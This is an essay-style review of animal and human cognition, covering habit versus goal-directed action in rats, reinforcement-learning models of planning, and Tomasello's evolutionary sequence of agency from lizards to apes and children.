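Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever until it became a habit, then gave some of them one unexpected session in which pressing earned sugar pellets instead of the usual grain, or grain instead of sugar. When the original pellets later lost their value, the rats that had experienced the switch pressed less, while the others kept pressing. In another experiment, eating an unrelated food for half an hour just before the test also made a habit goal-directed again.

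A habit can even change back into a goal-directed action during the test. Dezfouli and colleagues trained 20 rats until each had earned about 450 rewards of sugar water, then gave half of them an aversion to it. In the first five minutes of the test, which was run without rewards, the two groups pressed about equally often. In the last five, the rats with the aversion pressed less. The researchers suspect that the chunks had broken up into separate actions, though they acknowledge that the absence of rewards may have acted as a change of surroundings.

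Surroundings seem to affect whether an action is habitual. Bouton reports that rats' habits formed in one box became goal-directed in another, whereas their goal-directed actions stayed goal-directed after the move. De Wit and colleagues describe a similar effect in people. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but didn't do so in a meeting room.

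Bouton concludes that forming a habit suppresses an animal's knowledge of what its action achieves but doesn't erase it. He suggests that some of the human experiments that found no habit may have created one and then accidentally undone it. That is possible, but it makes the textbook claim harder to test, because practice could have created a habit even if none remains at the end of an experiment.

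Goal-directed actions and habits are distinct even if practice doesn't always turn one into the other. Watson and colleagues describe mice that learned to press the same lever for the same food in two settings, with a ratio schedule in one and an interval schedule in the other. The same mouse could press for the sake of the food in one setting and from habit in the other. An animal that acts from habit may therefore still be capable of goal-directed action, so a hierarchy that ranks animals by their capacities can't place an animal by how it controls a single action.

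## What do reinforcement-learning models say about habit and planning?

In the most influential account, an animal acts from habit when it looks up how much reward an action has brought before, and acts for a goal when it works out what the action will lead to. Both methods come from reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn from rewards. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time.

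### Two ways to value an action

Both methods give each action a value, which is roughly the reward an animal can expect if it takes that action. Model-free learning stores this value and corrects it after each experience. In the notation of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, slightly simplified, the correction is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *η*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

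In this equation, *s* is the animal's situation, such as standing at the lever, *a* is an action, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of that action in that situation. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value. After acting, the animal receives reward *r* and enters situation *s′*, where *a′* is any action it could take. "Max" means the highest value among those next actions. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate *η* sets how much a single experience changes the value. Both are between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the animal's surprise, the difference between how things turned out and what it expected.

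Model-based learning doesn't store a value for the action. It stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and calculates the value when the animal has to choose:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)[*R*(*s′*) + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

*T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the animal's learned estimate of the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to *s′*. *R*(*s′*) is the reward the animal currently expects there, and Σ sums over every situation that could come next. The animal has to calculate the "max" term in the same way, one step further ahead each time, until the sequence ends. In both formulas this term is zero if *s′* is the end of the sequence.

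Suppose pressing a lever always brings a pellet worth 1, and a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.2 starts with a stored value of 0 for pressing. Each press closes a fifth of the gap between the stored value and 1, so the value rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. After *n* presses it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.99 after 20. A model-based learner that knows pressing always brings a pellet calculates the value as 1 × 1 = 1, so both learners press.

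Suppose an experimenter makes the pellets worthless while the lever is out of reach. The model-free formula changes the value of pressing only when the animal presses, so the value stays at 0.99 and the model-free learner goes on pressing when the lever returns. The model-based learner changes *R* for pellets from 1 to 0. The next time it considers pressing, it calculates 1 × 0 = 0 and stops at once.

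The model-free learner also slows down if the test runs long enough without pellets. Each unrewarded press cuts the stored value by a fifth, leaving about 0.51 after three presses. But the value falls just as fast in an animal that still likes pellets, so devaluation makes no difference.

### Choosing by uncertainty

Model-based learning makes better use of limited experience. A real rat usually has to press the lever and then put its nose in the food tray. In a model-free learner with the same learning rate and no discounting, the first pellet raises the stored value of entering the tray to 0.2 but leaves the value of pressing at 0, because entering the tray had no stored value yet when the rat pressed. After the second pellet, the values are 0.36 and 0.04. A model-based learner could connect the press with the pellet after one trial.

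Looking ahead takes time and memory, and is prone to error. Most real situations have too many possibilities for an animal to consider them all, so it has to leave some out. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as noise that builds up with every step of the search. Looking up a stored value doesn't add this noise.

In their model, each system produces an estimate of an action's value and a variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The animal uses the estimate with the smaller variance. For example, if planning gives a lever press an estimated value of 0.6 with a variance of 0.01, and the stored value is 0.9 with a variance of 0.03, the animal acts on 0.6. This uncertainty is different from chance. If an animal is sure that a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time, the outcome of the next press depends on chance, but the value of pressing isn't uncertain.

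When the researchers simulated a rat pressing a lever for one food, planning was less uncertain early in training and the stored value was less uncertain later, so pressing became insensitive to devaluation of the food. Entering the food tray stayed sensitive, because it is closer to the food and takes less searching to evaluate. When a lever and a chain earned different foods, pressing also stayed sensitive, because the rat's experience was spread over more actions. Further practice wouldn't have changed this, because the model assumes that the world can change. Old experience therefore gradually loses its relevance, and neither system ever becomes completely certain.

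Daw and colleagues explain all of these patterns with one principle, which is a real achievement. Their account also makes habits look more sensible than in theories where impulse interferes with reason. The habit and planning systems work toward the same rewards, and habit takes over when it is likely to be more accurate.

Later findings fit the models less well. Bouton's rats stayed goal-directed after more than 1,000 pellets if only about half the tones brought a pellet. Rats can learn that a tone reliably has a 50% chance of bringing food, so it isn't obvious why they should have kept planning. The models also don't easily explain why researchers have repeatedly failed to create habits in people. People may search more accurately than rats, but that explains little without a separate way to measure how noisy their search is.

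The account makes an unusual prediction about rats that have been ill after eating a food. Balleine and Dickinson think such a rat often has to taste the food again to discover that it no longer likes it. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the food makes the planning system more certain, which helps it take control from the habit system. If so, rats with damage to the habit system shouldn't need to taste the food again.

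The brain might also choose between habit and planning on other grounds, such as whether planning is worth the effort. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn which system to use and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the choice.

### A shortcut that passes the devaluation test

An animal can respond to devaluation without planning step by step. In 1993 Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, which stores how often the animal expects to be in each later situation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that an animal could learn these expectations by the same kind of error correction as in model-free learning. To value a situation, it then needs only one round of multiplying and adding:

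*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *x*) *R*(*x*)

*V*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*, and *x* is any situation that could come later. *M*(*s*, *x*) is the number of times the animal expects to visit *x* after *s*, with later visits counting for less. *R*(*x*) is the reward the animal currently expects at *x*, and Σ adds up *M*(*s*, *x*) × *R*(*x*) for every *x*. If a press always brings one pellet, *M* from the press to the pellet is 1. Devaluation changes the pellet's *R* from 1 to 0, so the value of the press immediately falls to 0.

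The shortcut fails if the route to the reward changes. Suppose that the left entrance to a maze leads through a room to a box with 10 pellets, while the right entrance leads through a different room to a box with 1 pellet. Once an animal has learned this, the experimenter changes the maze and lets the animal explore from the two rooms onward, without going through either entrance. In one version the experimenter has swapped the contents of the boxes. In the other, each room now leads to the opposite box. Either way, the left entrance is now worth only 1. Without discounting, the three kinds of learner would value it like this:

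| Kind of learner | What it stores | Before the change | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | How good each entrance has been | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Successor representation | Which places each entrance eventually leads to | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Model-based | Where each single step leads | 10 | 1 | 1 |

After the routes swap, an animal with a successor representation knows that the left-hand room now leads to the box with 1 pellet. But it still has a stored expectation that the left entrance leads to the box with 10, and it can correct this only by starting from the entrance again.

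Momennejad and colleagues looked for this pattern in people. In one experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of three pictures that led to different rewards, and rated which opening picture was better. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the routes swapped, and rated the opening pictures again. Their preferences shifted more after the rewards changed than after the routes changed. Because a change of route still shifted preferences somewhat, the researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with some real planning.

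The researchers ran a second experiment to check whether people are just slower to learn about routes than about rewards. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a large new reward appeared in a room they had had little reason to visit. No route had changed, but a successor representation should still fail here, because the expected number of visits to that room is close to zero, so the new reward hardly counts. People did about as badly as when the routes changed, and worse than when the new rewards were in rooms they already expected to visit. This is good evidence against the explanation that people are just slower to learn about routes.

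Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) adapted the castle task for a larger experiment in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. Half of the 520 participants were high-risk drinkers. The participants searched either a virtual apartment for cash or a virtual bar for drinks. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted well to new rewards. When the routes changed, they were no more likely to switch paths than when they had no reason to switch. But they also adapted well to a new reward in a place they had rarely visited, which the usual successor representation can't explain.

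These people may have been planning but learned about routes more slowly than about rewards. Or they may have formed their expectations in the first few trials, when the task made them try every path once, so the number of visits they expected to the less rewarding places never fell close to zero. The second explanation fitted the data somewhat better, but Musial and colleagues say they can't clearly separate the two. In the bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free values, further evidence that surroundings affect how people choose.

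Passing a devaluation test is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it seems. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it now dislikes must know something about what pressing leads to, but it may be using a stored summary of the results instead of working through the steps.

### The two-step task

Many experiments on people use a different test, the two-step task, introduced in 2011. As Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe it in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a person first chooses A or B on each trial. Choosing A leads to place *a* 70% of the time and to place *b* the other 30%, while B does the reverse. The person then makes a second choice, and its chance of winning a reward drifts between 25% and 75% during the experiment.

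The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. If the bus to the beach was diverted to the market one day and you had an excellent lunch there, you'd go back by taking the bus that normally goes to the market. Similarly, a planner who chooses A, lands in *b* and wins should choose B next time. A simple model-free learner would choose A again, because A came before the reward. Most people's choices have looked like a mixture of the two.

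However, the task gives people little reason to plan. Suppose the best option in *a* wins 40% of the time and the best option in *b* wins 70%. Choosing A then wins 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and choosing B wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61%. Even this large difference between the places shrinks to 12 percentage points at the first choice, and participants have to discover it while it drifts. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials and the best simple model-free learner on 55.8%, while choosing at random wins 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same problem. With more reliable transitions and a larger difference between the places, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%.

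Some model-free strategies also look like planning. A well-practised participant could learn the rule "after a win in *b*, choose B" and follow it without considering where B leads. Akam and colleagues found that a simulated learner using such rules passed the usual tests for planning. It also won more often than a simple model-free learner in their version of the task, so an animal with thousands of trials has an incentive to learn them. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for mice in which the transitions change over time, so no fixed rule of this kind stays correct.

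The opposite mistake is also possible. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how researchers running their own version of the task got results that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects, and the signs of model-free learning disappeared. The resulting paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), shows that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of planner and model-free learner.

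A successor representation would also pass the standard task, because only the rewards change in it. A person's score is thus poor evidence of how much they act from habit. The score may depend on how well they understood the instructions or whether they found a clever rule.

### Habits without values

Model-free learning may be the wrong model of habit. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that a model-free learner still chooses by expected reward. They suggest that both model-free and model-based learning belong to goal-directed control, and that a habit is just a tendency to repeat an action often taken before in the same situation, whether or not it was rewarded.

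To adapt the earlier example, suppose each press moves the strength of a habit a fifth of the way toward 1. After 20 presses it is about 0.99, whether those presses earned 20 pellets or none. If the pellets stop, a model-free value falls with every unrewarded press, but a habit based on repetition gets stronger with every press and weakens only when the animal does something else.

Such a habit can't start on its own, because something must first make the animal press. In this theory, goal-directed control does that, and the habit system later learns to repeat whatever the animal does often. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon switches to favouring B, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the simulated animal has chosen B consistently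 for some time.

Brain studies also provide evidence against the idea that model-free learning produces habits. If it did, its signals should appear in the regions that habits depend on. Most studies have instead found that these signals overlap with those of model-based learning, mainly in regions associated with goal-directed behaviour, although a few have found the two in separate regions.

This seems a serious objection to treating "model-free" and "habitual" as synonyms, as many researchers do. But repetition alone can't explain habit either, because Bouton's rats all had plenty of practice and only those that could reliably expect a pellet formed a habit. Miller and colleagues' model would probably have to explain the difference by adjusting how much weight goal-directed control gets.

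### Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

Model-free learning closely matches Dennett's Skinnerian creature, since neither requires knowledge of what an action leads to. The formula also shows how such a creature could learn a long sequence in which only the last action brings food, because the stored value of the next step can stand in for a reward.

Model-based learning matches the Popperian creature well if "Popperian" means considering where an action would lead. The possible actions are the variants, and the predicted reward is the test. Clatterbuck asked what could select among imagined actions if there is no homunculus in the head. These models select by arithmetic, using predictions that the animal has built up from what followed its earlier actions. They show that looking ahead doesn't require a homunculus, though they don't explain how animals evolved the ability.

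Shea and colleagues describe preliminary evidence that rats look ahead in this way and think through their options. It comes from recordings of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that respond to particular locations. Before a rat chose between two routes through a maze, these cells became active in a pattern that reflected first one route and then the other.

The match is worse if we use "Popperian" as loosely as Dennett sometimes does. An animal that got sick after eating a certain berry could store a low value for eating it and avoid the next one. That would make the animal Popperian in the loose sense, but a Skinnerian creature could do the same, since avoiding the berry takes only a stored value.

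The successor representation is hard to place even on the stricter definition. An animal that relies on it can reject a lever because of what the lever leads to, without first pressing it. If a route changes, however, the animal must go through the whole sequence again to relearn it, much as a Skinnerian creature would. Dennett could accept an intermediate case, but such a case means that one successful devaluation test is not enough to determine which floor of the tower an animal belongs on.

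The models also don't imply that planning depends on habit learning. The model-based formula doesn't use stored action values, so in principle an animal could plan without being able to learn in the model-free way. Having both is useful because an animal can look a few steps ahead and use stored values to estimate what comes after, a common technique in reinforcement learning. Selection could therefore favor keeping both even if neither depends on the other.

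If Miller and colleagues are right that habits grow by repetition alone, the Skinnerian creature is still a model-free learner, but its learned actions aren't habits. It tests actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards. Habits would involve no such test, so they wouldn't be a form of generate-and-test and wouldn't belong on any floor of Dennett's tower.

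## How does Tomasello's sequence run from lizards to apes?

Michael Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) describes a sequence in which each stage adds a layer of control over what the animal does. In this account, early vertebrates pursued goals and adjusted their behavior as they went. Early mammals could also compare possible actions before choosing one, and early great apes could also check whether they had chosen well. Humans then added shared agency, which lets people pursue goals together.

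Tomasello (2024), in *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of the book, argues that agency depends on how behaviour is controlled, not on how complex it is. Weaving a web is at least as complex as anything a squirrel does, but the spider's evolved biology largely controls the weaving. A squirrel's tendency to hide nuts is also inborn, but no inborn programme could specify where to put this particular nut today, so the squirrel has to look around and decide.

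Whether behaviour is innate or learned is a separate question. A chimpanzee sometimes uses an unfamiliar tool flexibly the first time it finds one, before it could have learned from using it.

### The feedback-control model

Tomasello models every agent as a feedback-control system, which has a goal, perceives its surroundings, compares what it perceives with the goal, and acts to reduce any difference. The standard example is a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C and measures 17°C, it turns on the heating until the room reaches 20°C, which takes longer if a window is open. A timer that runs the heating from six to eight every morning has no feedback, so it does the same thing whether the room is freezing or already too hot.

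Tomasello hypothesizes that agency evolved where surroundings were too unpredictable for fixed responses, so animals did better if they could assess the situation and decide for themselves. An evolved, fixed response works for swallowing, where the same stimulus always calls for the same action, but not for catching an insect that could fly off in any direction.

Feedback alone would be a very weak criterion for agency, since a thermostat has it. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a blog post on the book, Tomasello says scientists infer agency when an organism acts flexibly toward its goal even in new circumstances. The organism must be able to choose whether to act or which action to take.

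Tomasello calls the nematode *C. elegans* an "animate actor" instead of an agent. The worm is about a millimetre long and moves through organic muck eating bacteria. It moves on if it finds none, and it moves away from certain harmful substances. Tomasello says it is hard to imagine a worm with only 302 neurons having a goal, let alone pursuing one flexibly.

The worm can be classically conditioned, but that doesn't refute Tomasello, because a new smell can come to trigger an old movement without giving the worm any more choice about whether to move. The worm's small number of neurons is weaker evidence against agency. A thermostat has no neurons and still compares a measurement with a set value, and a worm that keeps moving until it finds bacteria might be doing something similar. If the worm isn't an agent, the reason must be that its behaviour is inflexible, and only tests in unfamiliar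 conditions could show that.

*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* argues that there is no reason to start with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Tomasello doesn't really disagree, since he thinks most living animal species have some agency and even ants, spiders and bees make a few tightly limited decisions. He starts with vertebrates because he wants to trace the line that led to humans.

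### Lizards and go/no-go decisions

Suppose a hungry animal sees a caterpillar on the branch below. It could jump down, or walk back to the trunk and climb down. On Tomasello's account, a lizard considers one action at a time. If the jump looks good, the lizard jumps, and if the caterpillar has moved by the time the lizard lands, it turns and tries again. If the jump doesn't look good, the lizard stays where it is, and may later notice the trunk and set off that way. Tomasello calls these go/no-go decisions.

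Lizards face a lot of uncertainty, because most of them hunt insects that dart about, and other animals hunt them. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* applies Tomasello's account to videos of lizards. In one, a pet lizard charges at a cricket, misses, and chases it in short bursts until it catches it. In another, a frilled lizard stops eating when it notices a python, spreads its frill, and runs up a tree. Stopping everything in this way is the only kind of inhibition that Tomasello attributes to animals at this stage.

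These animals represent the actual situation, especially its opportunities and dangers. In *Attention in evolutionary perspective*, Tomasello (2025) argues that animals attend to whole scenes that matter to a decision, not to isolated stimuli. But he also describes goals as situations that the animal imagines and wants to bring about. If so, even a lizard has to represent something that isn't the case yet, such as having caught a cricket. On this account, it still can't imagine different actions and their results.

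An animal therefore needs much less to count as one of Tomasello's goal-directed agents than a rat needs to pass a devaluation test. A lizard could follow a cricket through every turn without knowing what charging at it will achieve.

The videos show that lizards adjust what they do, but they don't show that lizards never compare two options. A series of go/no-go decisions can look just like a comparison. Suppose the jump is worth 5 to the lizard, the safer route by the trunk is worth 8, and the lizard takes the first option it notices that is worth more than 4. If it notices the trunk route first, it takes that route, as it would if it had compared the two. The two processes lead to different choices only if the lizard notices the jump first.

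A good experiment therefore needs a tempting wrong option. Tomasello discusses several such experiments in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), but they involve human babies, whom he also considers goal-directed agents until they are about nine months old. An eight-month-old who sees someone hide a toy under a cloth quickly pulls the cloth away. In a harder version with two cloths, the baby finds the toy under cloth A, then watches someone put it under cloth B. Babies of this age often look under A again, and they don't reliably look under B until about 11 months. Until about that age, babies also tend to reach straight for a toy behind a glass barrier instead of reaching around it, and they bang into the glass even after several failures.

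Tomasello thinks these babies see an opportunity and go for it without considering the alternative. But a baby who compared both cloths and then couldn't resist reaching for A would make the same mistake. He accepts that poor inhibition is part of the explanation, and replies that choosing one option always involves suppressing the other. That seems reasonable, but then it is hard to tell from the mistake alone whether the baby failed to compare the cloths or failed to hold back. The results apply to lizards only if lizards and babies control their actions in the same way.

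### Squirrels, rats and either/or decisions

A squirrel in the same tree might look back and forth between the caterpillar and the trunk. Tomasello, whose own example uses a nut, interprets these looks as the squirrel considering whether to jump or climb by the trunk before it forms an intention and acts. If it imagines falling short, it can suppress the urge to jump and use the trunk instead.

He attributes this to an "executive tier", a second layer of control that supervises the first. It simulates possible actions, their obstacles and their likely results, then chooses an action and monitors its progress. A squirrel can represent possibilities as well as the actual situation, and can hold back one particular action in favour of another, whereas a lizard can only freeze.

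Tomasello considers other creatures the main source of uncertainty for agents. A squirrel burying a nut has to find soil soft enough to dig and watch for thieves and predators. He connects the new tier with mammals' larger brains and with their longer childhoods, which give them more time to learn and play.

Looking back and forth isn't strong evidence that an animal is comparing two things, because each might attract it in turn. Rats look back and forth before choosing a path in a maze, a behavior Edward Tolman called "vicarious trial and error". Recordings of rats' place cells are more persuasive evidence of comparison, because the cells' activity reflected first one route and then the other before the rat chose.

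Other evidence comes from opt-out tests, which let an animal choose between attempting a problem for a large reward and taking a small reward for certain. Suppose an animal earns three pellets for picking the correct one of four pictures, none for a wrong answer, and one for opting out. If it has a 90% chance of being right, it would earn 2.7 pellets on average by trying, so it should try. If it can only guess, it would earn 0.75 on average, so it should opt out.

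In opt-out tests, dolphins, rats and many primates tend to attempt easy problems and often decline hard ones. Tomasello sees this as evidence that they compare the options. But Tomasello (2022) also says in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that animals typically need many hundreds of trials in the classic version of the test before they use the opt-out response strategically. Over that many trials, a model-free learner could store a low value for attempting any problem that looks or feels difficult. It could then opt out without imagining the result of either choice.

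Herrmann and colleagues ran a more convincing test in 2015. They showed three-year-old children a small reward nearby and then a large one farther away, and demonstrated that going for one meant giving up the other. An agent limited to go/no-go decisions should tend to take the first reward it sees. *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* reports that the children generally succeeded, doing about as well as chimpanzees but not as well as six-year-olds. This is good evidence that children and chimpanzees can make either/or decisions, but it doesn't show whether the ability evolved with the first mammals or much later.

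### Great apes and second thoughts

Suppose a chimpanzee has decided to climb down to the branch where it glimpsed the caterpillar, and then sees leaves moving on a different branch. According to Tomasello, it can recognise that its decision may be wrong, look at the first branch again and change its mind before moving. This requires a third tier, which he calls the reflective tier and later the metacognitive tier. It supervises the decisions of the executive tier, which in turn supervises actions.

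Tomasello suggests that competition for food favoured this extra control. Fruit tends to grow in clumps, and a dominant animal can take over a whole tree, so its subordinates need ways to get food despite it. But he admits that the ecological conditions in which the change happened are unknown.

Rational agents can also represent why things happen, including the physical causes of events and the goals behind others' actions. emptywheel's *Great Apes as Rational Agents* (2023) gives the example of apes that fish for ants and termites with sticks. If no stick is nearby, they tear a twig from a tree and strip it.

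Chimpanzees seem to know what their rivals can see, too. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. One piece was in the open, and the other was behind a small barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often, even when they got a head start while the dominant's door was shut, so they couldn't have been reacting to what the dominant was doing. When the barrier was transparent, they chose the two pieces about equally often.

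Tomasello thinks apes came to understand others partly by attributing to them the states they monitored in themselves. Karg and colleagues tested a similar idea. A chimpanzee first learned that it could see through the screen lid of one box but not through the solid lid of another. The researchers then moved the boxes so that both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzee, though it could still see the food through holes underneath. A human competitor saw the boxes from the original angle. The chimpanzees tended to leave the food under the screen and take the food under the solid lid, apparently because they had worked out from their own experience that the human could see through the screen.

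Neither experiment shows that apes examine their own decisions. To test whether they do, researchers have mostly looked at whether apes seek information when they need it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* traces this work to a chimpanzee named Sarah, who could have a reward immediately or wait for a better one. Each reward was in an opaque container. She could look into one container before choosing, and tended to when she wasn't sure which held the better reward.

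In 2001, Call and Carpenter hid food in one of two tubes. When apes had seen where the food went, they chose a tube more or less immediately. When they hadn't, they bent down and looked inside the tubes first.

Call ran a more detailed study with all four kinds of great ape (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) to test whether the apes were just following a rule to search whenever they couldn't see food. They were more likely to check when the food was especially valuable or when more time had passed since they learned where it was. When they had heard the food rattle in a tube, they didn't check. If they looked into one tube and found it empty, they chose the other without looking. A simple search rule doesn't easily explain all these results.

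However, Tomasello interprets the 2001 study differently for apes and for children. Call and Carpenter also tested two-year-olds, who looked for the hidden object when they hadn't seen where it went. In 2022, Tomasello described the apes as reflecting on their own decision-making. In 2024, he argued that the reflective tier appears in children only after the age of three, and suggested that the two-year-olds were monitoring a feeling of uncertainty about what they could do. If such monitoring is enough to explain the toddlers' behaviour, it may be enough to explain much of the apes' too.

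### Checking a belief against new evidence

A better test would be whether apes can doubt something they already believe. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) tested 18 apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds. Each subject chose between two boxes, each with a reward visible through a window. Before handing anything over, the experimenter turned the boxes 90 degrees to show a second window in each. In some trials, lenses in the windows made the reward that had looked smaller now look larger. The subject could choose again immediately or look in from the top first. The researchers excluded subjects who hadn't looked inside during warm-up trials, when looking was the only way to find out what was there.

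Apes and five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, looked inside more often when the two views conflicted than when they agreed. When the views conflicted, subjects were also more likely to look first in the box that the new view counted against. O'Madagain and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain if the subjects were thinking only about the new evidence.

This is the best evidence for the reflective tier, but it isn't conclusive. The new view counted against the box the subject had chosen first, so an ape that was surprised by the new view and simply went back to its earlier choice would also look there first, without comparing its reasons. The evidence for a difference between the groups is also indirect. Taken on its own, this experiment found no significant difference between apes, three-year-olds and five-year-olds in the effect of conflicting views.

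The groups differed more clearly when the researchers compared these results with a second experiment, in which a partner created the conflict by choosing the other box. This time even three-year-olds rechecked, but the apes seemed to ignore the disagreement. The apes had noticed their partners' choices, because they followed them 63% of the time when they had no information of their own, compared with about 90% for children. Apes were more sensitive to conflicting physical evidence than to a partner's disagreement, while three-year-olds showed the opposite pattern.

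### Living animals as stand-ins for ancestors

Minds don't leave fossils, as Tomasello pointed out in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He therefore uses living lizards as a model for the first land vertebrates, squirrels for the first mammals, and chimpanzees for the first great apes. This assumes that each living species has kept the relevant kind of control from its ancestors, even if it has changed in many other ways.

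The assumption is safest when every living branch of a family has the ability. All four kinds of great ape look for missing information, so their common ancestor probably did too, unless the ability evolved more than once.

Showing that an ancestor lacked an ability is harder. Mammals didn't evolve from lizards, and the two lineages split more than 300 million years ago. Even if living lizards have no executive tier, an earlier ancestor might have had one that the lizard lineage later lost. Birds make this possibility harder to rule out. They are more closely related to lizards than mammals are, and Tomasello thinks crows and parrots have almost certainly evolved executive control similar to that of mammals, presumably independently. He leaves them out of the book as "a story for someone else to tell".

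Even chimpanzees may be a poor guide to our ancestors. Moll (2016) raised this objection to an earlier reconstruction by Tomasello, which used chimpanzees as a model of their last common ancestor with humans. The African apes have evolved for at least six million years since that ancestor lived, and fossil and molecular evidence suggests that they changed a great deal. The ancestor apparently didn't walk on its knuckles, and may not have swung from branches.

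The first great apes lived much earlier still. The experiments on orangutans and gorillas help because an ability that all living great apes share was probably present in the first ones, even if chimpanzees have changed since. The experiments give less support to Tomasello's explanation of why the ability evolved, which depends on what early apes ate and how they competed for food.

### The same stages in children

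Tomasello (2024) later argued in *Agency and Cognitive Development* that children pass through comparable stages. In his account, babies begin as goal-directed agents, who represent only what is actual. At 9 to 12 months they become intentional agents, who can also represent what is possible. At 3 to 4 years they become metacognitive agents, his later name for rational agents, and can represent what must be so or what people ought to do.

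Tomasello argues that learning can't be the whole explanation, because otherwise children could learn anything at any age. That doesn't quite follow, since some things depend on earlier learning. A child who can't count will struggle to learn multiplication, however mature their brain is. He gives learning an important role, but he thinks inherited forms of control mature at certain ages and limit what a child can learn before then.

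Some of the evidence for a change at around three comes from a card-sorting task. Children sort cards by colour and then have to sort the same cards by shape. In versions designed for young children, they do very badly at two and a half and quite well between three and three and a half. After nine studies, Zelazo and colleagues thought the best explanation was that children had become able to see the same object in more than one way, rather than that their memory or inhibition had improved. Tomasello attributes the change to the new metacognitive tier, which lets children think about how they have classified something. But in O'Madagain and colleagues' experiment with the boxes, only the five-year-olds rechecked conflicting physical evidence, so the timing seems to depend on the task.

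Children also go through the stages in a different order from the one in which Tomasello thinks they evolved. He places the reflective tier before shared agency in evolution, but toddlers begin to share goals and attention with adults at around their first birthday, some two years before he thinks they can reflect on their own decisions. If he is right about children, a person can take part in at least a simple form of shared agency before becoming a rational agent.

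## What sets socially normative agency apart?

A socially normative agent regulates itself by standards it shares with a partner or a group. A chimpanzee that walks away from a joint task may miss out on food and learn not to do it again, but a child who walks away has also let someone down, and by about age three seems to know it. Tomasello thinks that only humans are agents of this kind, and that our ancestors became such agents in two steps.

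### From partners to groups

In *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, Tomasello (2019) places the first step between about 2 million and 400,000 years ago. Competition from other species may have pushed early humans toward food that no one could get alone, such as large game. Each then needed a partner, and partners began to form a "we", with a shared goal and a role for each. Tomasello calls this joint agency.

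Two individuals can have the same goal without sharing it. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, give the example of two people who each want a box open and know this about each other, but compete to be the one who opens it. They share the goal only if each wants them to open it together and both know this. They may make a joint commitment, with one saying "Shall we?" and the other "OK". After that, either can fairly rebuke the other for giving up or for taking too much of what they get.

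The second step, collective agency, came with modern humans about 200,000 years ago. Groups were growing and competing with one another, so people had to coordinate with members of their own group they had never met. They did so through customs that everyone in the group knew and knew the others knew. One person can't release another from a group's norm the way two partners can release each other from an agreement. Any member may enforce the norm, even one who loses nothing when someone breaks it.

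Both steps change the feedback loop that Tomasello uses to model every agent. Suppose Ana has agreed to hold a ladder while Ben clears the gutter, and she wanders off to answer her phone. If Ben's only standard is his own goal, her absence is an obstacle like a gust of wind, and he looks for another way to steady the ladder. If they are a joint agency, both can compare what Ana is doing with what her role requires. Ben can complain, and Ana can accept that he is right or come back before he notices. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* places this feedback loop in the "we" that the agreement creates. The comparing still happens in Ana's head or in Ben's, but they share the standard and the right to correct either of them by it.

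This suggests two tests. First, an agent that cares only about its own reward has nothing left to correct once it has the reward, while a joint agency isn't finished until both partners have theirs. Second, if the partners agree to stop, neither has done anything wrong, although one may still be disappointed.

### Sharing and quitting

Three-year-olds tend to pass the first test. In an experiment that Tomasello describes, pairs of children began a joint task, and one child unexpectedly got her reward early. Most of these children kept working until their partner had a reward too. They helped more often than children who were asked for similar help outside a joint task. In the same situation, the first chimpanzee to get a reward went off to eat it.

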